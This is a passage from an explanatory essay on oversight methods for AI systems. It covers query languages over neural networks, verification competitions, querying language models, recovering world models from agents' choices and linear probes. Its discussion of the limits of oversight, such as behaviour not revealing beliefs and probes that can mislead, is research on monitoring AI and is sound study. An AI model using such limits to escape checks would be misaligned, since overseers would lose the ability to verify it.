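The first part requires that x gets the loan, and the second that no successful application is closer to *a*. (Grohe and colleagues write "> 0.9". Since the output of these networks changes continuously, no input is the closest one strictly above a threshold, so the formula here uses "≥".)

An algorithm can answer any FO(R) query about a network of ReLU units, the units described earlier that compute max(0, z). Proof search in a first-order knowledge base, by contrast, may never finish.

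FO(SUM) works on the tables. Its variables range over the network's units, and its formulas can refer to connections, to weights w, and to biases b, which are the constants that units add to their sums. It also adds summation to first-order logic, which makes it resemble SQL. Take a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output. To ask whether the output is positive when the input is *val*, a user writes:

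0 < b(out) + Σₓ w(x, out) · ReLU(w(in, x) · *val* + b(x))

The sum runs over all hidden units x, so the formula repeats the network's calculation. FO(SUM) can also express questions that FO(R) can't, such as whether the first hidden layer has more than a million units, or which units we could remove without much effect on the output for a given input.

A query is model-agnostic if it has the same answer for any two networks that compute the same function. All FO(R) queries are model-agnostic, because the language can refer only to the function a network computes. Only some FO(SUM) queries are model-agnostic.

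### A worked example

Consider a network with one input v and two hidden units. The units' input weights are 1 and −1, their output weights are both 1, and their biases are 0. The output has a bias of −2. The network computes:

F(v) = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v) − 2 = |v| − 2

When v = 3, the hidden units output 3 and 0, so F(3) = 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. The answer to "is the output positive?" is yes. When v = 1, they output 1 and 0, so F(1) = −1 and the answer is no.

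Now double the first unit's input weight to 2 and halve its output weight to ½. When v = 3, the unit outputs 6 but contributes ½ × 6 = 3, as before. The same is true for every v, so the rescaled network computes the same function. We can also split the original first unit into two copies, each with input weight 1 and output weight ½, and again the function stays the same. Here is how the three networks compare:

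| Query | Original | Rescaled | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the output positive at v = 3? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the output positive at v = 1? | No | No | No |
| Do all inputs within 1 of v = 3 give outputs within 1 of F(3)? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which input closest to 1 gives an output of at least 0.9? | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Is any connection weight greater than 1? | No | Yes | No |
| How many hidden units are there? | 2 | 2 | 3 |
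| At v = 3, how many hidden units could we remove, one at a time, and change the output by less than 2? | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The answers to the queries about outputs don't change, because they depend only on the function. The rescaling leaves the number of hidden units the same but the split changes it, so getting the same answer on one pair of networks doesn't prove that a query is model-agnostic. The last row shows that judging units individually can be misleading. In the original network, the first unit contributes 3 to the output at v = 3. After the split, each of its two copies contributes 1.5, so either one looks dispensable, although removing both would change the output by 3.

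Whether an overseer needs more than model-agnostic queries depends partly on what belief is. For a strict dispositionalist, two networks that compute the same function know the same things, so any query about their knowledge should be model-agnostic. A representationalist could say the networks store different things, and would then want a language like FO(SUM) in addition to model-agnostic queries.

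### What the languages can express

*Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) reviews how much computation FO(SUM) queries require and what they can express. Their data complexity, which is how the computation required grows with the size of the network when the query is fixed, is in uniform TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve the problems in this class, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. These include gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. Evaluating an FO(SUM) query is therefore well suited to parallel computing.

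FO(SUM) queries take little compute, but a user has to know the network's depth before writing a query that evaluates it. The formula above works for one hidden layer. Two hidden layers need a sum inside a sum, and each further layer adds another level of nesting. Grohe and colleagues proved in 2024 that without a bound on depth, the only model-agnostic queries FO(SUM) can express are trivial ones, which have the same answer for every network. For example, it can't express "F(0) = 0". This is because a formula can only relate units within a limited distance of each other, and we can always push units further apart by inserting long chains that pass values along unchanged.

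If the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, FO(SUM) can express every linear FO(R) query, meaning every query that multiplies variables only by constants. The robustness and counterfactual queries are both linear if we measure distance by adding up the differences between features. Grohe and colleagues paraphrase the result as "SQL can verify neural networks." It is surprising because FO(R) variables range over all real numbers, while FO(SUM) variables range only over units. The proof works because a ReLU network's function consists of finitely many linear pieces. These pieces meet where units switch on or off, so a formula can identify each piece by referring to a few units, and can cover infinitely many inputs by going through the pieces.

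FO(SUM) can also express integrals, and therefore averages over a range of inputs. In the worked example, both hidden units switch at v = 0, so between 0 and 4 the function is a straight line that rises from −2 to 2. The integral over a straight piece is its average height times its width, which here is 0 × 4 = 0. For a function with more pieces, an FO(SUM) term computes the switching points from the weights and adds up the integrals over the pieces.

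FO(R) can't express the integral of a function. To prove it, Grohe and colleagues describe a sawtooth function with an upward tooth for each member of one finite set and a downward tooth of the same size for each member of another. Its integral is zero exactly when the two sets have the same number of members, and first-order logic over the reals can't express that comparison.

### How a simple query can be hard

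The question "is the output ever nonzero?" is easy to write in FO(R), as ∃x F(x) ≠ 0. But Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*, prove that this query is NP-hard even for networks with one input and one output. It is also in NP, and so NP-complete, because every yes has a short proof: an input that gives a nonzero output. Nobody knows how to give a similarly short proof for every no. This is a problem for an overseer, who will often want to establish that a network never does something.

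The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the digits of the input. The binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, written as 0.a₁a₂a₃…, assign true or false to each of the puzzle's statements. The network checks whether these choices satisfy the puzzle's conditions, so finding an input with a nonzero output amounts to solving the puzzle.

This seems to contradict the 2024 paper, in which Grohe and colleagues wrote that FO(R) queries on ReLU networks are in principle computable in polynomial time. But that claim measures time against the length of a quantifier-free formula for the network's function, and the NP-completeness result measures it against the size of the network. The formula can be exponentially longer than the network. For example, two ReLU units are enough to compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as v goes from 0 to 1:

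t(v) = 2 · ReLU(v) − 4 · ReLU(v − ½)

If a second layer applies t to the result, the function has two peaks, and a third layer gives it four. After 30 layers, the network has only 60 hidden units, but its function has 2³⁰ straight pieces, more than a billion. A formula that lists the pieces would be enormous. We could keep it short by using a variable for each unit's output, but the computation needed to process FO(R) formulas can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

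The query becomes easier if we fix the depth and the number of inputs. As Grohe points out, FO(SUM) can then express it, so it falls in TC⁰. The query may still take a lot of computation on large networks, since the amount can rise steeply as we allow more layers or inputs.

IFP(SUM) extends FO(SUM) with recursion (definitions that refer to themselves), so the same definition can evaluate a network of any depth. The user defines each unit's value in terms of the values of the units that feed into it. All values start out undefined. The program fills in the inputs, then every unit whose inputs all have values, and continues until nothing changes, much as forward chaining does in a knowledge base.

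Recursion can also produce unmanageably large numbers. If each unit in a chain squares the previous value, starting from 2, then after n steps the value is 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Grohe and colleagues therefore define a restricted version, scalar IFP(SUM), which forbids multiplying two recursively defined values, and they prove that its queries can be evaluated in polynomial time. It can express every polynomial-time model-agnostic query on networks whose weights stay reasonably small after we merge duplicate units, such as the two copies in the worked example. But it can't express the nonzero query unless all NP-complete problems have polynomial-time solutions, which most computer scientists doubt.

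Grohe and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that even unrestricted IFP(SUM) can't express every linear FO(R) query. They describe a language that can, by repeatedly rewriting the network into new structures. They call it a "nuclear option" because with unlimited repetition it can carry out any computation. All of these results are for feedforward networks with ReLU units. Grohe and colleagues leave transformers, the design behind current language models, to future work.

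### What verification tools can handle

Engineers already answer some FO(R) queries under the name of neural network verification. A typical task is to prove that an output stays within certain limits for every input in some region. Many tools do this by calculating bounds. Suppose we want to prove that the worked example's output stays below −0.5 whenever v is between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so the network's output is between −2 and 0. This is inconclusive, because the upper bound is above −0.5.

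The bound is loose because it allows both units to output 1 at once, which can't happen. The tool therefore splits the range at 0. For v between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0, so the network's output is between −2 and −1. The same bounds apply between −1 and 0, where the first unit outputs 0, which completes the proof. Real tools use tighter bounds, but each unit that could be either on or off may still double the number of cases.

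An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, and the time limits for all the queries in a benchmark could total at most six hours.

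The 2026 benchmarks include VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Some of its queries allow changes to a single pixel, others to the whole image. Its inclusion shows that teams are attempting queries on networks of this size, but is little evidence of how many they can answer.

Transformers are also hard to verify, so the team that proposed the competition's vision transformers, which are image classifiers, deliberately made them narrow and gave them just two or three layers. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For each query, a tool has 100 seconds to establish whether changing every input value by up to 1/255 could change the classification. Large language models are also transformers, but they have many billions of parameters, and an overseer would want to ask about far more varied inputs.

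Even a successful proof may not quite apply to the network people run. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it depending on the software and hardware. In 2026, the organisers checked every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but doesn't provide a standard of correctness independent of the implementation.

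### From pixels to pickaxes

The main objection to logical queries is that they are about the network's inputs and units, while an overseer wants to ask about things like pickaxes. This problem doesn't arise in the loan example, because people had already chosen features such as "is married" as inputs. The Minetest agent's inputs are brightness values, so a query in FO(R) about situations with two pickaxes in the inventory would have to define those situations in terms of brightness values, and nobody knows how to write such a definition by hand.

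A query can use terms other than the network's raw inputs if someone supplies a translation, which is sometimes another network. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The benchmark joins it to a second network that generates the images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. The combined network takes only these four numbers as input, so a query can be about positions and headings. However, the answer covers only images the generator can produce.

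In Minetest, the game's own rendering program could do this job. Let R(s) be the frames that the agent receives in game state s, and let F be the probability that it tries to put two pickaxes in one slot. The overseer could then ask:

∀s (twoPickaxes(s) → F(R(s)) < 0.01)

If a tool could evaluate this query, a yes would apply to every kind of pickaxe. But an agent that never stacks anything would also pass, so the overseer would have to check that it stacks dirt. Passing both checks would show only that the agent treats pickaxes as unstackable, which it could do without representing them as tools.

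To ask what the network represents, the overseer has to translate its activations into facts. The methods behind FO(SUM) also apply to the function that a single unit computes, so an overseer could ask which images most strongly activate the unit that EleutherAI identified as a tree detector. A person would still have to decide whether those images show trees. A probe, which is trained to translate activations into facts, could make that decision automatically. Because a simple probe is a small network, the overseer could attach it to the agent's network and query the two together. A correct query program would then correctly report when the probe outputs "tree", but the overseer would need other evidence that the agent uses those activations to represent trees.

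## The case for asking the system directly

Nobody can define a pickaxe in terms of brightness values, but a language model has already learned to use the word "pickaxe", so an overseer can ask it a question in ordinary words and leave the translation to the model. People who favour this approach treat a capable system as its own query interface. The approach also extends to agents that can't talk but accept goals, since an overseer can offer one a choice between two goals and infer from its choice what it has learned about the world.

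### Filling in the blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* whether a language model could stand in for a knowledge base. A user of a knowledge base can look up Dante's birthplace with the query (Dante, born-in, X). Petroni and colleagues instead gave language models cloze (fill-in-the-blank) sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and had them rank about 21,000 words as ways to fill the blank. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it ranked the right word first. A user can ask this way about any relation that a sentence can express, so nobody has to design an ontology.

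The best model was BERT-large, which had learned to guess missing words in Wikipedia articles and books. Here is how often it ranked the right word first, next to the score from always guessing the most common answer for that relation:

| Type of fact | BERT-large | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one relations, such as "capital of" | 74.5% | 1.8% |
| Many-to-one relations, where many things share an answer | 34.2% | 23.9% |
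| Many-to-many relations | 24.3% | 22.0% |
| Dates of birth | 1.4% | 1.9% |

The first row is good evidence that BERT-large had stored facts about particular countries, but the third row is not, because a program that always gave the same answer would have done nearly as well. Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT-large might have learned only which words tend to occur together. Its accuracy rose with how often the answer appeared in its training text, but not with how often the subject did.

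Some of the errors came from the marking. BERT-large completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs", which counted as wrong because the expected word was "dog". Other errors were real. For example, its top answer for what sodium sulfide consists of was "water". A knowledge base with no information about sodium sulfide would have returned "unknown", but a model given a cloze test always produces some word. The probability the model assigns to its answer can partly substitute for an "unknown", since BERT-large was more often right when that probability was higher.

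Researchers now usually ask models full questions, let them answer freely, and have another language model mark the answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. The three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, got 19% to 23% right. These models are small by current standards and the questions were deliberately obscure, so the scores are a poor guide to how much today's leading models can recall.

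### One question in several wordings

A knowledge base has one fixed name for each relation. If it stores "works-for", a query for "is-working-for" finds nothing. A language model accepts both wordings but may answer them differently. Petroni and colleagues argued that the models' scores were a lower bound on the knowledge they contained, because a different prompt might have produced the right word. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that researchers significantly raised BERT's scores by trying a more varied set of prompts.

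Trying different wordings helps an overseer less than it might seem to. A researcher who already has the right answer can tell which wording works best, but an overseer asking about latent knowledge has no answer to compare against. If two wordings produce different answers, the overseer can't tell from the answers alone which one to believe.

Some tests therefore measure consistency. Elazar and colleagues introduced ParaRel, a collection of reworded cloze questions, for this purpose in 2021. A simple consistency score is the percentage of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. A high score shows that the answer depends on the fact being asked about rather than on one particular wording. Suppose a model answers "Maputo" to three wordings of a question about Mozambique's capital and "Beira" to a fourth. Three of the six pairs agree, so the model is 50% consistent. A model that always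 answered "Beira" would be 100% consistent but wrong, so this score has to be read alongside accuracy.

Petroni and colleagues ran an early test of this kind. For up to 100 facts per relation, they took ten Wikipedia sentences expressing each fact and hid the answer. Predictions from the two BERT models and one version of the ELMo model varied least from sentence to sentence. But these models were also trained on the most Wikipedia text, so some of this consistency may have come from memorized sentences.

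Changing a question's meaning is as revealing as changing its wording. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes two tests. One inserts a "not", which should usually change the answer. The other puts a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", which shouldn't change it. The second test used only questions that BERT-large had already answered correctly, so the extra word must have caused any new mistake. The paper's subtitle, *Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly*, illustrates the errors these tests look for. An answer that depends on which word an overseer happens to mention first would be of little use to them.

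### Answers that a model can rank but doesn't give

When a model answers wrongly, it may never have stored the right answer, or it may have stored it and failed to produce it. Gekhman and colleagues tried to separate these cases by asking how well a model ranks possible answers. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every plausible wrong one. They defined the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

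K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

K depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues took some from the model's outputs, using either the probability that it would produce an answer or the probability that it would label the answer true when shown it. They took others from its activations, using a probe trained on separate questions to predict whether an answer is correct. If the probe ranks answers better than every output-based score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

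One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
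| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

An overseer who asked the model the question would most likely get the answer "BMW". Asking the model whether each answer is true works better, but "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and only the probe ranks both correct answers highest.

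Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. This increase is relative, so if the output-based score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, although the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. The share falls to 7.2% if we also require that the model had less than a 1% chance of producing the correct answer.

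These results show that silence or a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model hasn't stored a fact, but not that the overseer could have extracted it. In the Volvo example, the probe scored even the best answer below 0.5, so judging each answer separately would have meant rejecting all six. The correct answer also has to be among the candidates. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose from each model's own 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the correct answer by hand, which an overseer who doesn't know the answer can't do.

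The size of the gap is also uncertain. The definition requires comparing the probe with every possible way of scoring outputs, but the experiment tried only three and used one wording per question. A better prompt or training might have narrowed the gap, though whether training can make a model's answers honest is a separate question.

### Inferring knowledge from choices

The Minetest agent can't answer in words, but if an agent reliably achieves its goals, its choices must reflect how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that, for one broad class of agents, anyone who can query an agent's choices can recover a model of its environment from them. This challenges roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an intelligent agent needs no internal model because the world can serve as its own model.

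A world model here means a set of transition probabilities. For each state s, action a and next state s′, it gives the probability P that action a in state s leads to s′. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the full state. The agent must also accept goals and always pick the same action given the same goal and history.

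The simplest goals are to be in some state or take some action now, at the next step, or eventually. A composite goal combines these in sequence or as alternatives joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to carry out a series of repairs, or else to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every composite goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most:

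|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent gets more reliable or can handle longer goals. Even an agent that usually fails has to contain an accurate model if it meets this standard on long enough goals.

### A transition probability worked through

Suppose an agent in a simplified version of Minetest sometimes faces a stone block. If it swings its pickaxe, the block breaks with probability 0.7. The overseer doesn't know this number and wants to recover it from the agent's choices, using ten swings. The goal offers the agent two options:

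- Jump first. Then swing at a stone block ten times, returning to a block after each swing, and break *more than* k blocks.
- Swing first. Then do the same ten swings, but break *at most* k blocks.

The opening move has no effect on the ten swings that count. It just shows the overseer which option the agent has taken. The agent can't influence how many blocks break either, so a perfect agent picks whichever option is more likely to come true. The overseer repeats the query with larger and larger k until the agent switches from jumping to swinging:

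| k | Chance of more than k | Chance of at most k | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 15% | Jump |
| 6 | 65% | 35% | Jump |
| 7 | 38% | 62% | Swing |
| 8 | 15% | 85% | Swing |

The switch comes at k = 7. The algorithm subtracts a half and divides by the number of swings, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. (The proof of the general error bound leaves out the subtraction, so its estimate here is exactly 0.7.) Ten swings make a goal of depth 21, since each swing takes two steps and the opening move adds one. For a perfect agent, the error bound is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.14.

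An agent with a failure rate of 20% would still have to switch at 7, because swinging at k = 6 would give it a 35% chance of success and it needs at least 52%, which is 80% of the best available chance. With a failure rate of 50%, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. More swings would narrow the range again.

The overseer can use the same method to ask about stacking. The overseer picks a state with two bronze pickaxes in the inventory, the action of putting them in one slot, and the outcome in which they stack. Since the true probability is zero, an agent that meets the standard can never choose an option that requires the stacking to succeed, and the recovered probability is exactly zero. The overseer would learn that the agent's choices reflect the rule about bronze pickaxes without inspecting the network's internals, so the query is model-agnostic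 in the sense used earlier.

### What the overseer recovers

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, then queried them with goals of different depths. With a maximum depth of 10, the average error in the estimates fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents to 0.066 for the most experienced. With a depth of 100, it fell from 0.156 to 0.032. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still good on average.

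These agents planned with an explicit model that the algorithm didn't see, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model that is known to be there. For agents without an explicit model, the argument rests on the theorem. The environment is also very small, yet it has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, each of which needs its own series of queries. The number of possible frames in Minetest is vastly larger.

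Rare events are another difficulty. If swinging at a block releases lava once in a thousand times, 100 swings will most likely release none. The agent will prefer "no lava" to "some lava" from the start, and the method in the proof records the probability as zero. An agent can meet the competence standard without learning about such events, even though an overseer might care about them most.

We may learn nothing from the choices of agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove this with an environment where every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects, so we can't learn the probabilities from an optimal agent's choices. The Minetest agent that EleutherAI trained can't be queried this way either, because it pursues one fixed reward and doesn't accept goals. It also sees only part of its world. As its title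 states, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents with a partial view, but an agent must still accept new goals to be queried this way.

For an overseer, the theorem's main limitation is that it recovers how the world works, not what the agent believes. The two match because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds. An agent with a false belief about stacking would fail at some goals, so the guarantee would no longer apply to it. Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent only has to choose well according to its own model. The algorithm then returns that model, including its mistakes. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently, which is part of what the overseer wanted to find out.

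### Same behaviour, different beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), by three of the same researchers, shows that an overseer can conclude little from an AI's behaviour once circumstances change. This holds even when the AI has a causal model of its environment, always takes the action that is best according to that model, and correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where the overseer observes it.

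Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Two in five patients have good blood pressure and three in five don't. The AI knows exactly how often each treatment works in each group. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on everything the AI has seen but not on what happens next:

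| Patients | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The models differ about the three in five patients whose blood pressure was not good before. Nobody has observed how these patients respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good. In the first model, treatment 1 would then work for two of the three and treatment 0 for none. In the second, treatment 0 would work for all three and treatment 1 for none. The AI chooses treatment 1 for ordinary patients under both models, so an overseer cannot predict from its past choices which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

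Behaviour is more informative when the new situation resembles the old one. Suppose that nine in ten patients already had good blood pressure, and that the patients in this group helped by treatment 1 made up 80% of all patients, against 40% for treatment 0. Even if the remaining tenth all responded to treatment 0 and none to treatment 1, treatment 0 would work for only 50% of all patients, against 80% for treatment 1. The overseer could then be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues give a general formula for when an overseer can rule out a decision. They also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

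This is consistent with the recovery theorem. Richens and colleagues give the agent new goals in an unchanged environment, while Bellot and colleagues change how the environment works. Complete transition probabilities may not determine which of two simultaneous changes causes the other, but an agent needs to know that only when something interferes with one of them.

### Iron and bronze pickaxes

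The 2019 post's objection to testing has the same structure. An overseer who tests only iron pickaxes can't tell whether an agent has learned "tools don't stack" or only "iron pickaxes don't stack". Adding bronze pickaxes still leaves out steel pickaxes, damaged pickaxes, and pickaxes that a later version of the game might introduce. However many cases the overseer tests, some rule fits all of them and fails on an untested one.

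Random testing supports a weaker claim. If an overseer tests the agent in 300 randomly chosen situations and it never tries to stack a pickaxe, they can be about 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than 1% of situations drawn in the same way. This is enough for many purposes, but if the overseer draws from situations that never contain bronze, the test gives them no evidence about how the agent would act when bronze is present.

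If the agent can talk, the overseer can ask for the general rule, and one sentence about all tools would cover cases that no one thought to test. But the overseer would still have to check, one move at a time, that the agent follows the rule it stated. The recovery algorithm doesn't generalize from iron tools to bronze ones either, because it estimates each transition separately. In a small, fixed environment, the overseer could check the general rule by querying every transition, but only if the agent is competent at all the goals in the queries. Checking that competence means comparing the agent with the best possible one, which requires the knowledge of the environment that the overseer wanted to get from the agent.

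## The case for probes trained on internal activations

Questioning an agent works only if the agent cooperates. A language model has to answer, and an agent that accepts goals has to pursue them. Supporters of probing want to read facts from the agent's activations, regardless of what it says or does.

Chalmers calls the long-term aim thought logging. A second system would take the details of the agent's computation as input and keep a running list of its beliefs, goals and other attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the new goal of making that move, and then the move. The entries have to be propositions, because a log of concepts couldn't distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans". Chalmers thinks no current technique is broad and reliable enough for thought logging, and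 he expects the work to take decades. A probe does a small part of that work by checking whether one possible entry belongs in the log.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether the Minetest agent registers that it has a pickaxe in its inventory. Training a linear probe takes four steps:

1. Run the agent through many games and save the activations of one layer at each moment. The saved numbers for one moment form a list, h.
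2. Label each moment 1 if the inventory contains a pickaxe and 0 if it doesn't. The game's own records supply the labels.
3. Using some of the games, find a list of weights w and a constant b that bring σ(w·h + b) as close as possible to the labels.
4. Test the probe on the remaining games.

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, like the one each unit in the network computes from its inputs. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which serves as a probability. Training the probe doesn't change the agent's own weights.

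For a layer of three units, fitting might produce w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. If the activations are (1.5, 0.5, 1), then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 2, and the probe gives a pickaxe probability of σ(2), or 88%. If they are (0.2, 1, 0.4), the sum is −1.4 and the probability is 20%. The probe combines all three units, so it can read a fact from a distributed representation in which no single unit represents pickaxes.

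The test in step 4 has to use whole games that were left out of the fitting. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a probe tested on frames from the same games could succeed by memorising the frames it was fitted on. Researchers also keep probes simple because a large enough network could learn to spot pickaxes in the raw frames without any help from the agent. Its success would then not be evidence of what the agent had learned.

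Training a probe requires examples of both answers. "There is a pickaxe in the inventory" is true at some moments and false at others, but "a pickaxe is a tool" is always true in Minetest, so the probe would have no false examples to learn from. The overseer could test this indirectly by training a probe to separate shovels and axes from stone and dirt, then applying it to pickaxes. If the probe grouped pickaxes with shovels and axes, that would be some evidence that the agent represents them as the same kind of thing, although the probe might have learned to detect handles instead.

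### What to compare a score with

Suppose the overseer tests the probe on 1,000 frames, and the agent has a pickaxe in 50 of them. A probe that always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time. One that found 30 of the 50 pickaxes and raised 20 false alarms would be right 96% of the time. Scoring the two kinds of frame separately and averaging the results shows the difference more clearly. The second probe gets 60% of the pickaxe frames and 98% of the others right, an average of 79%, while the one that always answers "no" averages 50%.

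Another common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, no matter how rare the fact is.

Even a probe that beats the base rate may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from the language model ELMo. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as type 17. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can reproduce them only by memorising which word goes with which number. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

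| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predict real parts of speech equally well, but the large one predicts nonsense labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The choice of measure can also change conclusions about where a network stores information. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second on accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower on selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

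A control task rules out only the shortcut it imitates, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes a little too far in taking high selectivity to show that the activations encode the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. The task's random labels give "love" the same part of speech everywhere, though in English it can be a noun or a verb, so the ideal probe for the task would simply memorise each word's label.

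Researchers now design controls to test for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers transplant them into a run without that reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

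### An agent that plays capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used probes on an agent much like the one in Minetest. The agent learned to play capture the flag, a game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags, from only the pixels on its screen and the points it scored. It eventually won more often than strong human players. Unlike EleutherAI's wood-cutter, it has a memory, made up of activations that carry over from one moment to the next.

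Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?" They asked each one at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which makes 200 facts. For each fact, they trained a linear probe on the agent's memory, using 4.5 million game situations, and tested it on games not used to fit it. They counted a fact as known to the agent if the probe could decode it accurately enough.

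The agent's memory was especially informative about the past. A probe could tell whether both flags were loose away from their bases with an AUC of 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained by a simpler method. This is more impressive than decoding whether the agent is carrying a flag, which players can see on the screen. Anything visible on the screen may also be decodable from an untrained network, since even random weights pass on some of their input. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on an untrained copy of the agent as a baseline.

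They also probed copies of the agent saved at different stages of training to estimate when it learned each fact. It learned about its own base first, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging opponents and its teammate's situation. An overseer could do the same for the Minetest agent, at least for facts about the current situation.

Single units came to represent some facts. One unit was active when the agent's teammate held the flag and inactive otherwise. This information was spread over many units after 45,000 games but was concentrated in one by about 200,000. To count as selective, a unit had to identify a situation on its own with more than 97% accuracy. The base rate matters here too, because always answering "no" would be 98% accurate for a situation that arises 2% of the time.

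### Small worlds described in text

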